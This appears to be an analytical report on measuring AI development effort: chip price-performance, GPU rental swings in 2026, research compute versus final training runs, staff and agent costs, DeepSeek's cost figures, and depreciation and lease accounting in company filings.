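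With this way of pricing, the average can also rise without technical progress if spending moves from NVIDIA's chips to in-house ones. The TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 took about 5% of spending in the last quarter of 2025 and supplied about 11% of the performance sold. If their share of spending grows, part of the measured improvement will come from margin that NVIDIA no longer earns. Google has also begun to sell TPUs to outside customers, who will presumably pay a margin to Google instead.

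NVIDIA designed the H20 for China to comply with American export limits. A dollar spent on an H20 bought about a third as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100. An American and a Chinese company with equal budgets could therefore end up with very different amounts of FLOP. Converting a Chinese developer's compute into dollars at American chip prices would understate what it paid.

The 49% rate is calculated in constant 2025 dollars, using the consumer price index. Without this inflation adjustment, the rate is 45%. The adjusted rate is higher because a dollar was worth more in 2023 than in 2025, so converting to 2025 dollars raises the prices of older chips. Either rate works in the growth identity, provided the costs are in the same kind of dollars, adjusted or unadjusted.

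A more consequential choice is whether to adjust for consumer prices or for the price of computing. Suppose a developer's budget grows 3.5-fold in a year with 3% inflation, while each dollar buys 45% more computing. The budget has grown 3.4-fold after adjusting for consumer prices and 5.1-fold after adjusting for the price of computing. The second adjustment turns dollars back into a FLOP count, which removes the information that makes dollars worth tracking, namely what else the money could have bought. General inflation is therefore the right adjustment for measuring economic effort.

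The price of AI services is also a poor proxy for the price of computing. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that GPU rents rose during 2026 while the prices customers pay per token fell sharply. He attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A forecaster who used token prices to convert training budgets into FLOP would have assumed that computing was getting cheaper while GPU rents were rising.

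### Operations of different sizes

FLOP is also an imperfect measure because the work in one operation depends on how many bits, or binary digits, the chip uses to store each number. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise, but they need smaller circuits and the chip moves less data, so it can process more of them each second. Developers used to train mostly with 32-bit numbers, then moved to 16-bit ones, and have since moved some of the work to 8-bit. Blackwell chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers.

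An H100 shows how much the format matters. The costs below are for 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization and $2 per chip-hour.

| Format | Peak speed (teraFLOP/s) | Peak speed × bits | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 67 | 2,144 | $2.1 billion |
| 16-bit | 989 | 15,824 | $140 million |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 15,832 | $70 million |

All three runs have the same FLOP count, but the most expensive costs 30 times as much as the cheapest. The step from 32 to 16 bits is so large because recent AI chips have special circuits for multiplying grids of short numbers, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic doesn't use. This is one reason to be careful with the 2006–2021 trend, which compares only 32-bit speeds and so leaves out what developers gained by changing formats. The 16-bit trend also leaves out this gain, because it compares only 16-bit speeds.

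Epoch AI deals with this by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format. The third column of the table shows the effect. An H100 gets the same score whether its owner runs it in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so a change of format no longer looks like better hardware. (Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic doesn't fit the pattern, but hardly anyone would choose it for a large run.)

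The same correction could apply to training runs. A run of 10^26 FLOP is 1.6 × 10^27 bit-operations in 16-bit arithmetic and half that in 8-bit, and its cost also halves. Compute counted this way would follow spending more closely but would probably be a worse guide to capabilities. If a developer switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and the model comes out just as good, the weighted count still falls by 50%. The count would also be hard to calculate, since most runs mix formats and few developers publish the proportions.

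Bit-weighting can also count speed that buyers don't use. Epoch AI gives the GB300 about a third more performance per dollar than the GB200. NVIDIA lists the two with about the same speed in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, and the GB300 is faster only in 4-bit. Its higher score therefore appears to come entirely from 4-bit calculations, which are useful for running finished models but still uncommon in large training runs. Scoring the GB300 at its 16-bit speed would lower the series' growth rate from 49% to about 40% a year. For developers who train in 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, 40% is the better estimate. The growth identity still holds at this rate, because 3.5 × 1.4 is 4.9.

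All these figures are for peak speed, but utilization can change when a developer moves to new hardware. If a new chip offers twice the peak speed per dollar but utilization drops from 40% to 30%, the developer gets only 1.5 times as many operations per dollar. Peak figures probably overstate the early gains from each new generation of chips, since engineers need time to adapt their software.

### When old chips became more expensive

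In 2026, FLOP per dollar fell for many renters, after rising until then. Until late 2025, most people in the market expected H100 rental prices to keep falling as the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived, according to SemiAnalysis. Instead, the middle of the price range for a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Demand for running AI models had surged, especially for coding agents. Memory chips had also become much more expensive, which raised the price of new servers and led some operators to delay or abandon new clusters.

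The composite index barely moved, staying between $2.80 and $2.84 throughout those six months in SemiAnalysis' own data. Providers that rent chips by the hour tend to keep prices fixed for long periods, so a change in demand first affects how many chips are free. By February 2026 none were free, so the posted price of $2.80 was not much use for estimating costs because nobody could rent at that price.

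Hourly rents rose later in the year. Ornn, a trading platform for computing, put the H100's rent at $3.28 an hour on September 7, up 22% from $2.69 a month earlier, according to the Korean report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). 정 attributes the rise to companies that couldn't get enough of the newest chips and turned to older ones. In November, an index from the data company Silicon Data stood at about $3.11, nearly 60% higher than a year before but still below its September 2024 level, according to the Chinese-language newspaper report *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (星島日報, 2026).

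These prices are hard to compare because each index includes different providers and kinds of deal. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in the same week of October, completed rentals from specialist cloud companies had a volume-weighted average price of $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. The table applies each price to the example run of 10^26 FLOP, which needs 70 million chip-hours.

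| Date | H100 rent measured | Price per hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 | $119 million |
| March 2026 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | $165 million |
| September 7, 2026 | Hourly rental (Ornn) | $3.28 | $230 million |
| October 16, 2026 | Completed rentals | $2.74 | $192 million |
| Mid-October 2026 | Advertised rates | $3.53 | $248 million |
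| November 2026 | Silicon Data index | $3.11 | $218 million |

At $3 an hour, the run costs $211 million instead of $140 million, which is 50% more for the same FLOP, using the same chips and electricity. FLOP usually overstates the growth in spending, but now understates it. A developer that rented only H100s and tripled its budget while rents rose by 60% would have less than doubled its computing.

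The additional $70 million is a transfer to the owners of scarce chips. It buys no more computation and adds no hardware wear. But the developer has put more money at risk and outbid other users who wanted those chip-hours.

Many developers didn't pay the new price. AI companies typically lease large clusters for four or five years, according to SemiAnalysis, so a run in 2026 may be billed at a rate agreed in 2024. A company with an old contract at $2 would record $140 million for the example run. But it could have sublet the chips at $3 and collected $211 million, so the run cost it that much in forgone income. SemiAnalysis had heard of renters dividing up their clusters and subletting them. An amortized estimate would miss the rise completely because it doesn't use rents.

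Rents also erased much of the advantage of newer chips. On September 7, Ornn's price for a B200, a Blackwell chip, was $6.75, or 2.1 times its H100 price. A B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so a renter paid nearly the same for each operation on either chip. One would expect this if users can switch between chips. When computing is scarce, the old chip's rent rises until it is no longer a bargain, so renters get little of the improvement in price-performance that buyers of new hardware get.

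The direction of prices became less clear in late November 2026, when The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply. Rents on multi-year contracts for some of NVIDIA's most advanced chips had fallen by 30% to 40% within weeks, according to a summary by the Chinese financial news service 财联社, *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). New American export controls had left more chips on the domestic market, while higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centers had reduced demand. SpaceX cut its rent for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Elon Musk confirmed the cut but said prices for the large clusters used in training were still rising.

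Hourly rents hardly followed. Ornn's B200 price fell 8.8% between November 8 and 24, but an Ornn executive called this a one-time dip, as Сизов reported in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a TechCrunch article. By December 5 the price was $8.92, up from $6.38 three months earlier. SemiAnalysis' index for the same chip had risen less, from $5.52 to $6.62.

Both sets of reports can be accurate because they concern different products. Hourly rents reflect how scarce chips are today, while five-year rents depend mostly on what owners and renters expect in the years ahead. Credit conditions also affect the two differently. According to an argument that 星島日報 attributes to the website ZeroHedge, some of the rise in short-term rents may come from lenders becoming less willing to finance chip purchases, which pushes would-be buyers to rent.

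Multi-year rents matter more for the cost of frontier training, since the largest developers mostly sign long contracts. A fall of 30% to 40% would let each dollar buy 43% to 67% more computing. That is about the gain that the hardware trend brings in a year, but it would have happened in a few weeks. The 60% rise in H100 rents over the preceding year was a similar change in the opposite direction. Such swings are small compared with ten years of improvement in chips, but they can double or cancel a single year's improvement.

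## Experiments, failed runs and staff

Most of the money that developers spend on building models goes to salaries and to computing other than the final training run. Before that run, researchers test ideas on smaller models, generate training data, and sometimes finish whole models that the company never releases. All of this counts as research compute, meaning the computing used to develop models rather than to serve customers.

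### How small the final run is

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up between a tenth and a quarter of research compute spending at three companies. The fourth column below is calculated from their figures. The last column shows the share of research FLOP that final runs would make up if all other research work achieved half the utilization of the final runs.

| Company and period | Research compute spending | Final runs' share of spending | Implied cost of final runs | Illustrative share of FLOP |
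|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | 18% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | 37% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | 22% |

OpenAI rented nearly all its computing in 2024, so its cloud bills cover almost everything it used. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, the company spent $3 billion on training compute and recorded another $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's portion of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the $1 billion and arrived at a total of $5 billion. If the cost was spread over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share would fall to 8%.

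Most of the $480 million is for one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of these ranges gives about $390 million. The top of all three gives $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of $5 billion. The exact share is quite uncertain, but it would take a much larger error to make final runs the main expense. The spending figures are also uncertain because they come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, and the last quarter was a forecast.

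For MiniMax and Z.ai, the total is more certain, but the cost of the final runs is harder to estimate. Both companies listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed their spending on research computing in their prospectuses. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to the models it released about a quarter later, because a developer pays for computing months before a model comes out. They took the models' FLOP from Epoch AI's database and converted it to dollars.

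They then repeated the calculation 50,000 times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from plausible ranges. The spread of the results shows how far off the estimate could be. Each repetition used one rental price and one utilization rate for all of a company's models. With separate draws for each model, high guesses for some would have offset low guesses for others, making the total look more certain than it is. If the companies paid $3 per chip-hour and achieved only 15% utilization, the final runs' shares would roughly double, and MiniMax's would be close to 50%.

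MiniMax's share also depends on Hailuo 02, a video generator whose training cost could be from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to 12.2%, close to Z.ai's. That figure is too low because it excludes Hailuo's training cost from the final runs but keeps the research behind Hailuo in the total.

### Shares of spending and shares of FLOP

During experiments, chips sit idle between short runs, jobs fail, and researchers stop to find bugs, but the company still pays for those hours. The table's last column shows how large this effect could be. OpenAI's final runs account for a tenth of the spending but would account for nearly a fifth of the FLOP, and MiniMax's for under a quarter of the spending but more than a third of the FLOP.

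Nobody outside the companies knows the real ratio of utilization rates, and the gap may be shrinking because a growing part of a final run is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from graded results. The chips spend much of that time generating the attempts, which leaves much of their capacity unused. Denain and Wu put utilization during reinforcement learning at 5% to 20% in the main text of their article and 1% to 10% in the appendix, compared with 15% to 35% for ordinary training.

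A company can also move computing between projects without changing the total. In August 2026, OpenAI confined its Astra models to higher-security systems after early evidence that they might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in one type of training work fell by 59% the following week, and that other models used about 85% of the freed capacity. An outsider who tracked only the flagship model's FLOP would have concluded that the company's effort had fallen sharply, although its chips were nearly as busy as before.

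### Why an earlier study assumed less

Cottier and colleagues assumed that the final run accounts for a much larger share of development compute than the table shows. To estimate the compute used to develop a model, they multiplied the final run's compute by a factor of 1.2 to 4, with a median of 2.2. The shares in the table imply factors of 4.4 for MiniMax, 8.1 for Z.ai and 10.4 for OpenAI.

Their evidence came from older projects. Adding GPT-3's smaller versions to the main model gives a factor of 1.14, which they considered too low because it leaves out failed runs and other experiments. The BLOOM project used about 63% of its compute on smaller models, for a factor of 2.7. The OPT-175B team put its total cost at "roughly 2x higher" than that of its largest run. By one estimate, Meta as a whole used half as much compute for experiments as for training, for a factor of 1.5.

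The two sets of numbers partly measure different things. Cottier and colleagues tried to estimate the computing behind one model, while Denain and Wu count everything a company spent on research computing, including basic research and models it never released. The comparison also depends on efficiency. If experiments run at half the utilization of final runs, the factors in FLOP are 2.7 for MiniMax, 4.6 for Z.ai and 5.7 for OpenAI, so one of the three falls within the older range.

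Some of the remaining difference is probably real. BLOOM and OPT-175B replicated or closely resembled GPT-3, so their developers could copy a design that OpenAI had already tested. A company at the frontier has to find out which ideas work at scale, so companies that follow the leaders should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few for a firm conclusion.

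A factor of 2 or 3 is still a reasonable assumption for the cost of a particular model. A forecaster estimating how much computing a whole company puts into research should use a factor closer to 5 or 10, at least in dollars.

### What the staff cost

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of researchers, engineers and managers for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra:

staff cost = contributors × share of a full-time job × yearly pay × years of development

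The papers introducing the models list contributors but rarely report how much time each person spent. For every model except Gemini Ultra, the study assumes that each contributor did between 5% and 80% of a full-time job, with a median of 20%. GPT-4's 284 contributors are therefore equivalent to 57 full-time staff at the median, 14 at the low end and 227 at the high end. For Gemini Ultra, which had 941 contributors, the study varies the assumed workload by role. It assumes only about 1% of a full-time job for each of the 428 people listed simply as "Contributors".

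Base salary is $140,000 to $160,000 a year, and taxes and benefits add 25% to 40% to that. Equity, meaning shares or similar claims on the company's future value, adds another $35,000 to $490,000 a year. The median total is $330,000, so GPT-4's 57 full-time staff would have cost about $19 million a year.

On these assumptions, staff account for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing the four models, computing hardware for 47% to 64%, and energy for 2% to 6%. The hardware for GPT-4 comes to about $90 million over its whole development, compared with $4 million for GPT-3. Given hardware's share of the total, GPT-4 would have cost between $140 million and $190 million to develop.

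The 49% figure is for Gemini Ultra and is probably too high for a typical frontier model, because Google's own chips keep its hardware costs low and the long contributor list may overstate how many people did much of the work.

The staff shares also depend on the factor of 2.2 for experiments. With a factor of 10, GPT-4's hardware would have cost around $400 million, and the same staff would have made up less than a fifth of the total cost. The true share would be somewhat higher, because the total should also include the people who ran the extra experiments.

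### Why equity is hard to count

Without equity, the staff share drops to about 20–33%. Equity has a large effect because its value is uncertain. The top of the study's equity range is 14 times the bottom, compared with a 14% difference for salaries. Cottier and colleagues warn that the pay estimates may be especially unreliable for young companies, such as OpenAI in its early years.

Suppose an engineer receives shares worth $130,000 for a year's work and the company's value then rises tenfold. The shares are now worth $1.3 million, though the engineer did the same work and the company paid no cash. Existing shareholders bore the cost, because each of them owns a slightly smaller part of the company. The shares' value on the day of the grant is the better measure of effort, since it shows what the company was willing to give up for the work, while their later value mostly reflects how well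 the company has done since.

The sums that adjusted figures leave out are no longer small. Sacra, a research firm that covers private technology companies, reports that Anthropic's operating margin in the third quarter of 2026 was negative 3%, or 15% on adjusted figures, which exclude stock-based pay and non-cash donations. On revenue of about $17 billion, the difference is $3.1 billion. Matching donations made up about $2 billion of that, and most of the remaining $1.1 billion or so was presumably stock-based pay.

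### Where three companies' money went in 2025

Whole-company budgets show how spending divides between staff and computing, and don't require estimates of contributors' hours. Epoch AI compiled these budgets for three companies. The percentages are shares of total expenses, including stock-based pay.

| Expense | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
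| Research compute | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Serving customers | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | $2.9 billion (30%), including other costs | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
| Other | Included under staff | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |
| Total | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

Computing accounts for more than half of expenses at all three companies, from 57% at MiniMax to 70% at Anthropic. These shares include the computing that serves customers, which Cottier and colleagues left out of their study of GPT-4 and the other models. A fairer comparison counts only staff and research compute. Staff account for 25% of that combined spending at MiniMax, 28% at Z.ai and at most 41% at Anthropic. These shares are broadly in line with the study's 29% to 49%, although company payrolls also include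 salespeople, lawyers and others who don't develop models.

The Anthropic column is the least certain, because it relies on The Information's reporting of projections from December 2025. The company's later prospectus allows a rough check. Figures in *AI*, Parekh's (2026) newsletter article on the filing, imply compute and infrastructure costs of about $0.9 billion in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.4 billion in the second. Sacra puts the first nine months at $4.4 billion, so the third quarter cost about $2 billion. The fourth quarter would have to cost $2.4 billion to reach the table's $6.8 billion for research and customers together. That is plausible given how quickly costs were growing, and may even be low.

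The figures for MiniMax are slightly inconsistent. Epoch AI puts research compute at $142 million for nine months, while Denain and Wu use $141 million for a twelve-month period that includes those nine months. If the nine-month figure is right, the twelve-month total must be higher than $141 million, and final runs made up less than 22.6% of it.

### Higher pay and the amount of work

Companies have since offered a few researchers far more than the study's median pay of $330,000 a year. In June 2025, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million, about 300 times that median. Meta's executives replied that only a handful of senior people received offers on that scale.

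High pay for top researchers mostly raises the price of effort. Few people have led the training of a frontier model, and higher pay can't quickly increase their number. When one company hires such a person from another, the industry has no more researchers than before.

A project might spend $100 million on computing and $50 million on staff. If pay triples and the team stays the same, the total cost rises from $150 million to $250 million, and the staff share rises from a third to 60%. The researchers do the same work and the FLOP count doesn't change. The extra $100 million is a transfer to people with scarce skills, much as higher chip rents in 2026 were a transfer to the owners of scarce chips.

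Higher pay can also increase the amount of work done. It may attract physicists, traders or engineers from other fields, persuade people to stay instead of retiring on their shares, or encourage more students to enter the field. The company that wins the bidding gains a researcher even if the industry doesn't. A very high offer is also good evidence of how much a company is willing to stake, which is one meaning of "effort".

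A forecaster could separate the price of research labor from its quantity by dividing the growth in staff spending by the growth in pay for comparable jobs. If spending on researchers triples while pay doubles, the amount of research labor has grown by half. Comparable jobs are hard to find because the largest offers go to people whose work is not at all typical, so a headcount is often more useful, though cruder.

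At the largest companies, staff pay is now a smaller share of the total cost than it was for GPT-4. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the amount in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A thousand researchers at $1 million each would cost $1 billion, or 2% of that. The $50 billion also covers serving customers, but research compute alone would probably still cost far more than those researchers.

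### When agents do the researchers' work

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software on their own, are making it harder to separate spending on staff from spending on computing. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of agent time a day at the prices customers pay, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. These figures cover everyone in the research organization, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

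Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, about the base salary that Cottier and colleagues assumed. At $7,000 a day, the total is $1.75 million, more than five times their median for salary, benefits and equity combined. OpenAI's own cost is lower, because customer prices include a margin. Epoch AI considered a 50% margin plausible for OpenAI's services in 2024. At that margin, $600 of usage costs OpenAI $300 to provide, which would rent four H100s for a day at about $3 an hour each.

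The growth has been fast but uneven. Willison (2026), a programmer, read the median off OpenAI's chart as about $50 in April and $150 in June. It stayed near $150 into July, then rose to roughly $600 by late August. He guesses that the jump came when staff gained access to the model that later became GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that spending has recently been doubling about every month. If growth comes in bursts with each new model, extrapolating that rate for even half a year would be risky.

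This spending is hard to classify. When an agent writes code that a researcher would otherwise have written, the cost moves from salaries to computing, and work that would have used almost no FLOP adds to the company's total. A company that replaced some of its programmers with agents could therefore report a sharp rise in research compute while doing the same work for less money. The FLOP of the final run would not reflect this change, since the agents' work takes place outside that run.

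A dollar total that includes both salaries and computing avoids this problem, provided it values the agents at what they cost OpenAI. If it used customer prices instead, the total would include profit that OpenAI pays to itself.

Time is no better as a common unit. OpenAI calculates that its research organization now uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one in the first months of the year. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, even if the agent spends all of it on a dead end. People also still provide much of the direction. In the preceding six months, they had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

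More research labor is also worth less without more computing to test its ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that expresses this in a formula:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress, but doubling only labor raises it by 46%. Even if every agent-workday were as good as a human one, OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday would make labor 4.1 times as large and progress 2.2 times as fast. A company that spends all of a budget increase on agents or salaries gets less progress for the money than one that also pays for more experiments. The exponents are assumptions, but this conclusion doesn't depend on their exact values.

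Tadepalli applies this to Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, attributed 80% of the acceleration in the company's research over the past year to AI. Tadepalli argues that more productive researchers gave Anthropic a reason to buy more research compute, and that AI's share falls below half when this increase is included. Much of the disagreement is about how to divide credit between AI and compute, which grew together. Data on how companies allocate their chips would help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces that the company will share such data and let outside evaluators monitor it.

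### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known case of confusing the cost of a training run with the cost of a research program involves the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its report on V3, a language model released in December 2024, gives the cost of training as $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million H800 chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. heise online's *DeepSeek*, a German news report, notes that the company used 2,048 chips, so the run would have taken about 57 days.

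A month later, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step. Many people took the V3 figure as the cost of matching the best American systems and compared it with the billions that American companies were spending. NVIDIA lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

The V3 report says its $5.576 million figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and "ablation" experiments, in which developers remove or change one part of a design to see how much it contributes. The figure is also a calculated rental cost, not a record of what DeepSeek paid for chips.

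In September 2025, DeepSeek reported a training cost of $294,000 for R1, or 147,000 chip-hours at $2 each. This figure is even easier to misread because it covers only the additional training that turned V3 into R1. Training V3 and then R1 cost $5.87 million in total, excluding experiments and salaries.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $294,000 | The additional training that turned V3 into R1 |
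| $5.576 million | V3's final training run |
| $25 million to $58 million | Research compute, if V3's run was 9.6% to 22.6% of it |
| About $61 million | 2,048 chips at $30,000 each, the H100's price |
| About $1.6 billion | All servers available to DeepSeek, in SemiAnalysis' estimate |

The third row is only an illustration, which applies the shares from OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai to DeepSeek. DeepSeek had other models besides V3 in that period and may have needed more or fewer experiments than those companies. The fourth row excludes servers and networking, which roughly double the price of a cluster.

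SemiAnalysis' January 2025 estimate includes chips that DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it. The analysts estimated that operating the servers cost another $944 million. According to heise online, they concluded that the $5.6 million was only a small part of the total cost.

That conclusion is correct, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek's figure was wrong. The servers also ran experiments, other models, customer requests and the hedge fund's trading, so only part of their cost belongs to V3. The Interconnects newsletter's *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* first said that "the cited numbers are not yet true". It later added that this referred mainly to how the public read the numbers, because DeepSeek had stated what its figure excluded.

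The fair comparison is with another final training run. Meta's run for Llama 3.1 405B would have cost $62 million at the same $2 per chip-hour, 11 times as much as V3's. That difference is impressive, but far smaller than the comparison with billions of dollars suggested.

FLOP figures would have let a reader compare DeepSeek's V3 with Meta's Llama directly. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a twelfth of Llama's 3.8 × 10^25. The chip-hours differ by nearly the same factor, so DeepSeek's chips did about as much arithmetic per hour as Meta's. DeepSeek saved money by building a strong model with much less computation, not by buying computation at a fraction of the usual price.

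But FLOP alone would also have made DeepSeek look unimportant. Training V3 took only a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. R1, the model that alarmed investors, would have added about 1% to 3% to V3's total, assuming 5% to 20% utilization for reinforcement learning. Those figures leave out the company's access to more than a billion dollars' worth of servers and the experiments through which it learned to train a strong model with so little compute.

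## How company accounts change the figures

A company that pays $800 million for a training cluster, the estimated price of the one behind GPT-4, must decide how much of that sum to charge to each year. Most companies use straight-line depreciation, which spreads the price evenly over the hardware's expected service life:

charge for a run = purchase price × days used ÷ (365 × service life in years)

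The hardware for a 90-day run costs about $66 million if the company depreciates the cluster over three years, and about $33 million if it does so over six. The chips, the computation and the cash paid are the same either way. Under three-year depreciation, a run in the cluster's fourth year has no hardware cost in the accounts.

### How long a server lasts

Accounting rules let each company estimate the service life, as long as its auditor finds the estimate reasonable. The large cloud companies have mostly lengthened their estimates. The table lists the changes disclosed in their annual reports up to January 2025 and applies each company's latest figure to the 90-day run.

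| Company | Service life of servers | Charge for the run |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3 years, then 4 (2020), 5 (2022), 6 (2024), and 5 for some servers (2025) | $33 million or $39 million |
| Alphabet | 3 years, then 4 (2021) and 6 (2023) | $33 million |
| Microsoft | 3 years, then 4 (2020) and 6 (2022) | $33 million |
| Meta | 4 years, then 5 (by 2023) and 5.5 (2025) | $36 million |

Alphabet's 2023 change to the estimated life of its servers reduced that year's depreciation by $3.9 billion, and Meta expected a $2.9 billion reduction from its 2025 change. Measured by yearly expenses, the companies' computing effort would appear smaller by those amounts, even though the accounting changes didn't reduce the number of servers. Amazon shortened the estimated life of some servers because technology was developing faster, particularly in AI.

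Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argued in November 2025 that the depreciation schedules were far too long. He wrote on X that NVIDIA's products go out of date in two or three years, so companies shouldn't spread their cost over six. He estimated that the big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, and that by 2028 this would inflate Oracle's profits by 27% and Meta's by 21%. NVIDIA replied in a memo to analysts that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because the chips stay in service that long, and that A100s from 2020 were still heavily used.

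Rental prices provide a rough check on depreciation schedules. A $30,000 H100 costs about $60,500 with its share of server and network equipment, using the factors from Cottier and colleagues. Spread over continuous use, that is $2.30 an hour for three years or $1.15 for six. One-year contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 covered the six-year charge but not the three-year one, even before electricity. A year later, one index of H100 rents stood at about $3.11. A chip bought at the start of 2023 would by then have been fully written off on a three-year schedule, yet renting it out for a full year at that price would bring in $27,000.

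A three-year schedule was clearly too short for the H100. Six years is harder to defend than rental prices suggest, because a shortage raised those prices and even the earliest H100s won't be six years old until late 2028. Chips also lose value fastest when they are new. At the economic depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues assume, a chip keeps 72% of its value after one year and 38% after three. A six-year schedule leaves 83% and 50%, which supports Burry's argument about the early years. A five-year schedule leaves 40% after three years, close to the market-based 38%, and puts the 90-day run at $39 million.

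### Buying, leasing and renting

Depreciation only affects companies that own their hardware. A developer that rents computing from a cloud company records the cost as an expense when it receives the service, and has no capital expenditure (capex). Leases fall between owning and renting. American rules distinguish an operating lease, whose cost appears as the same expense each year, from a finance lease, which is recorded much like buying the equipment with a loan.

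The table applies each treatment to the $800 million cluster. It assumes that the lessor or cloud company recovers the price over five years with 6% interest, which takes $190 million a year. (A real cloud contract would also cover buildings, power and profit.)

| Arrangement | Capex at the start | Yearly operating expense | Interest, shown separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud contract | None | $190 million | None |
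| Operating lease | None | $190 million | None |
| Finance lease | None in cash | $160 million | $48 million at first, falling to $11 million |
| Cash purchase, five-year life | $800 million | $160 million | None |
| Cash purchase, six-year life | $800 million | $133 million | None |

Even capital expenditure (capex) is defined differently from company to company. Microsoft's headline capex includes the full value of new finance leases, whereas Meta's includes only the lease repayments it makes during the year.

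Capex can be very misleading for a company that rents its compute, as Anthropic does. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, appeared on October 26. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts capex for the first half of the year at only $482 million. Compute and infrastructure expense in the same six months was $8.945 billion, nearly 19 times as much, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

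That ratio will probably change. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) explains that until recently, Anthropic mostly bought cloud services and recorded the expense as capacity became available. Anthropic now increasingly leases equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom, and spreads the cost over time. Divided evenly, those leases come to about $32 billion a year. If they count as finance leases, part of that cost will appear as interest, and Anthropic's operating expenses will grow more slowly than its use of computing. Tully reports that Anthropic also plans to buy some chips and install them in data centers that others operate, which would raise its capex.

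### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, added results for the third quarter.

| Item | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure expense | $8.9 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.7 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating profit | $1.6 billion | About $2.5 billion |
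| Changes in the value of financing instruments | $72.4 billion | $21.9 billion |
| Net loss | $80.7 billion | $23.3 billion |

The second row comes closest to measuring AI effort. It covers more than serving customers, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, so it presumably includes training and experiments. It came to 56% of the quarter's $17.5 billion in operating expenses.

About half of Anthropic's computing costs in the third quarter were for computing bought at unusually high prices. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. Anthropic doesn't say how much more. If the premium was 50%, the same computing would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts. In that case, the 77% rise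 in computing costs from the second quarter would have been only about 47% at constant prices, assuming that Anthropic had bought little short-term computing before.

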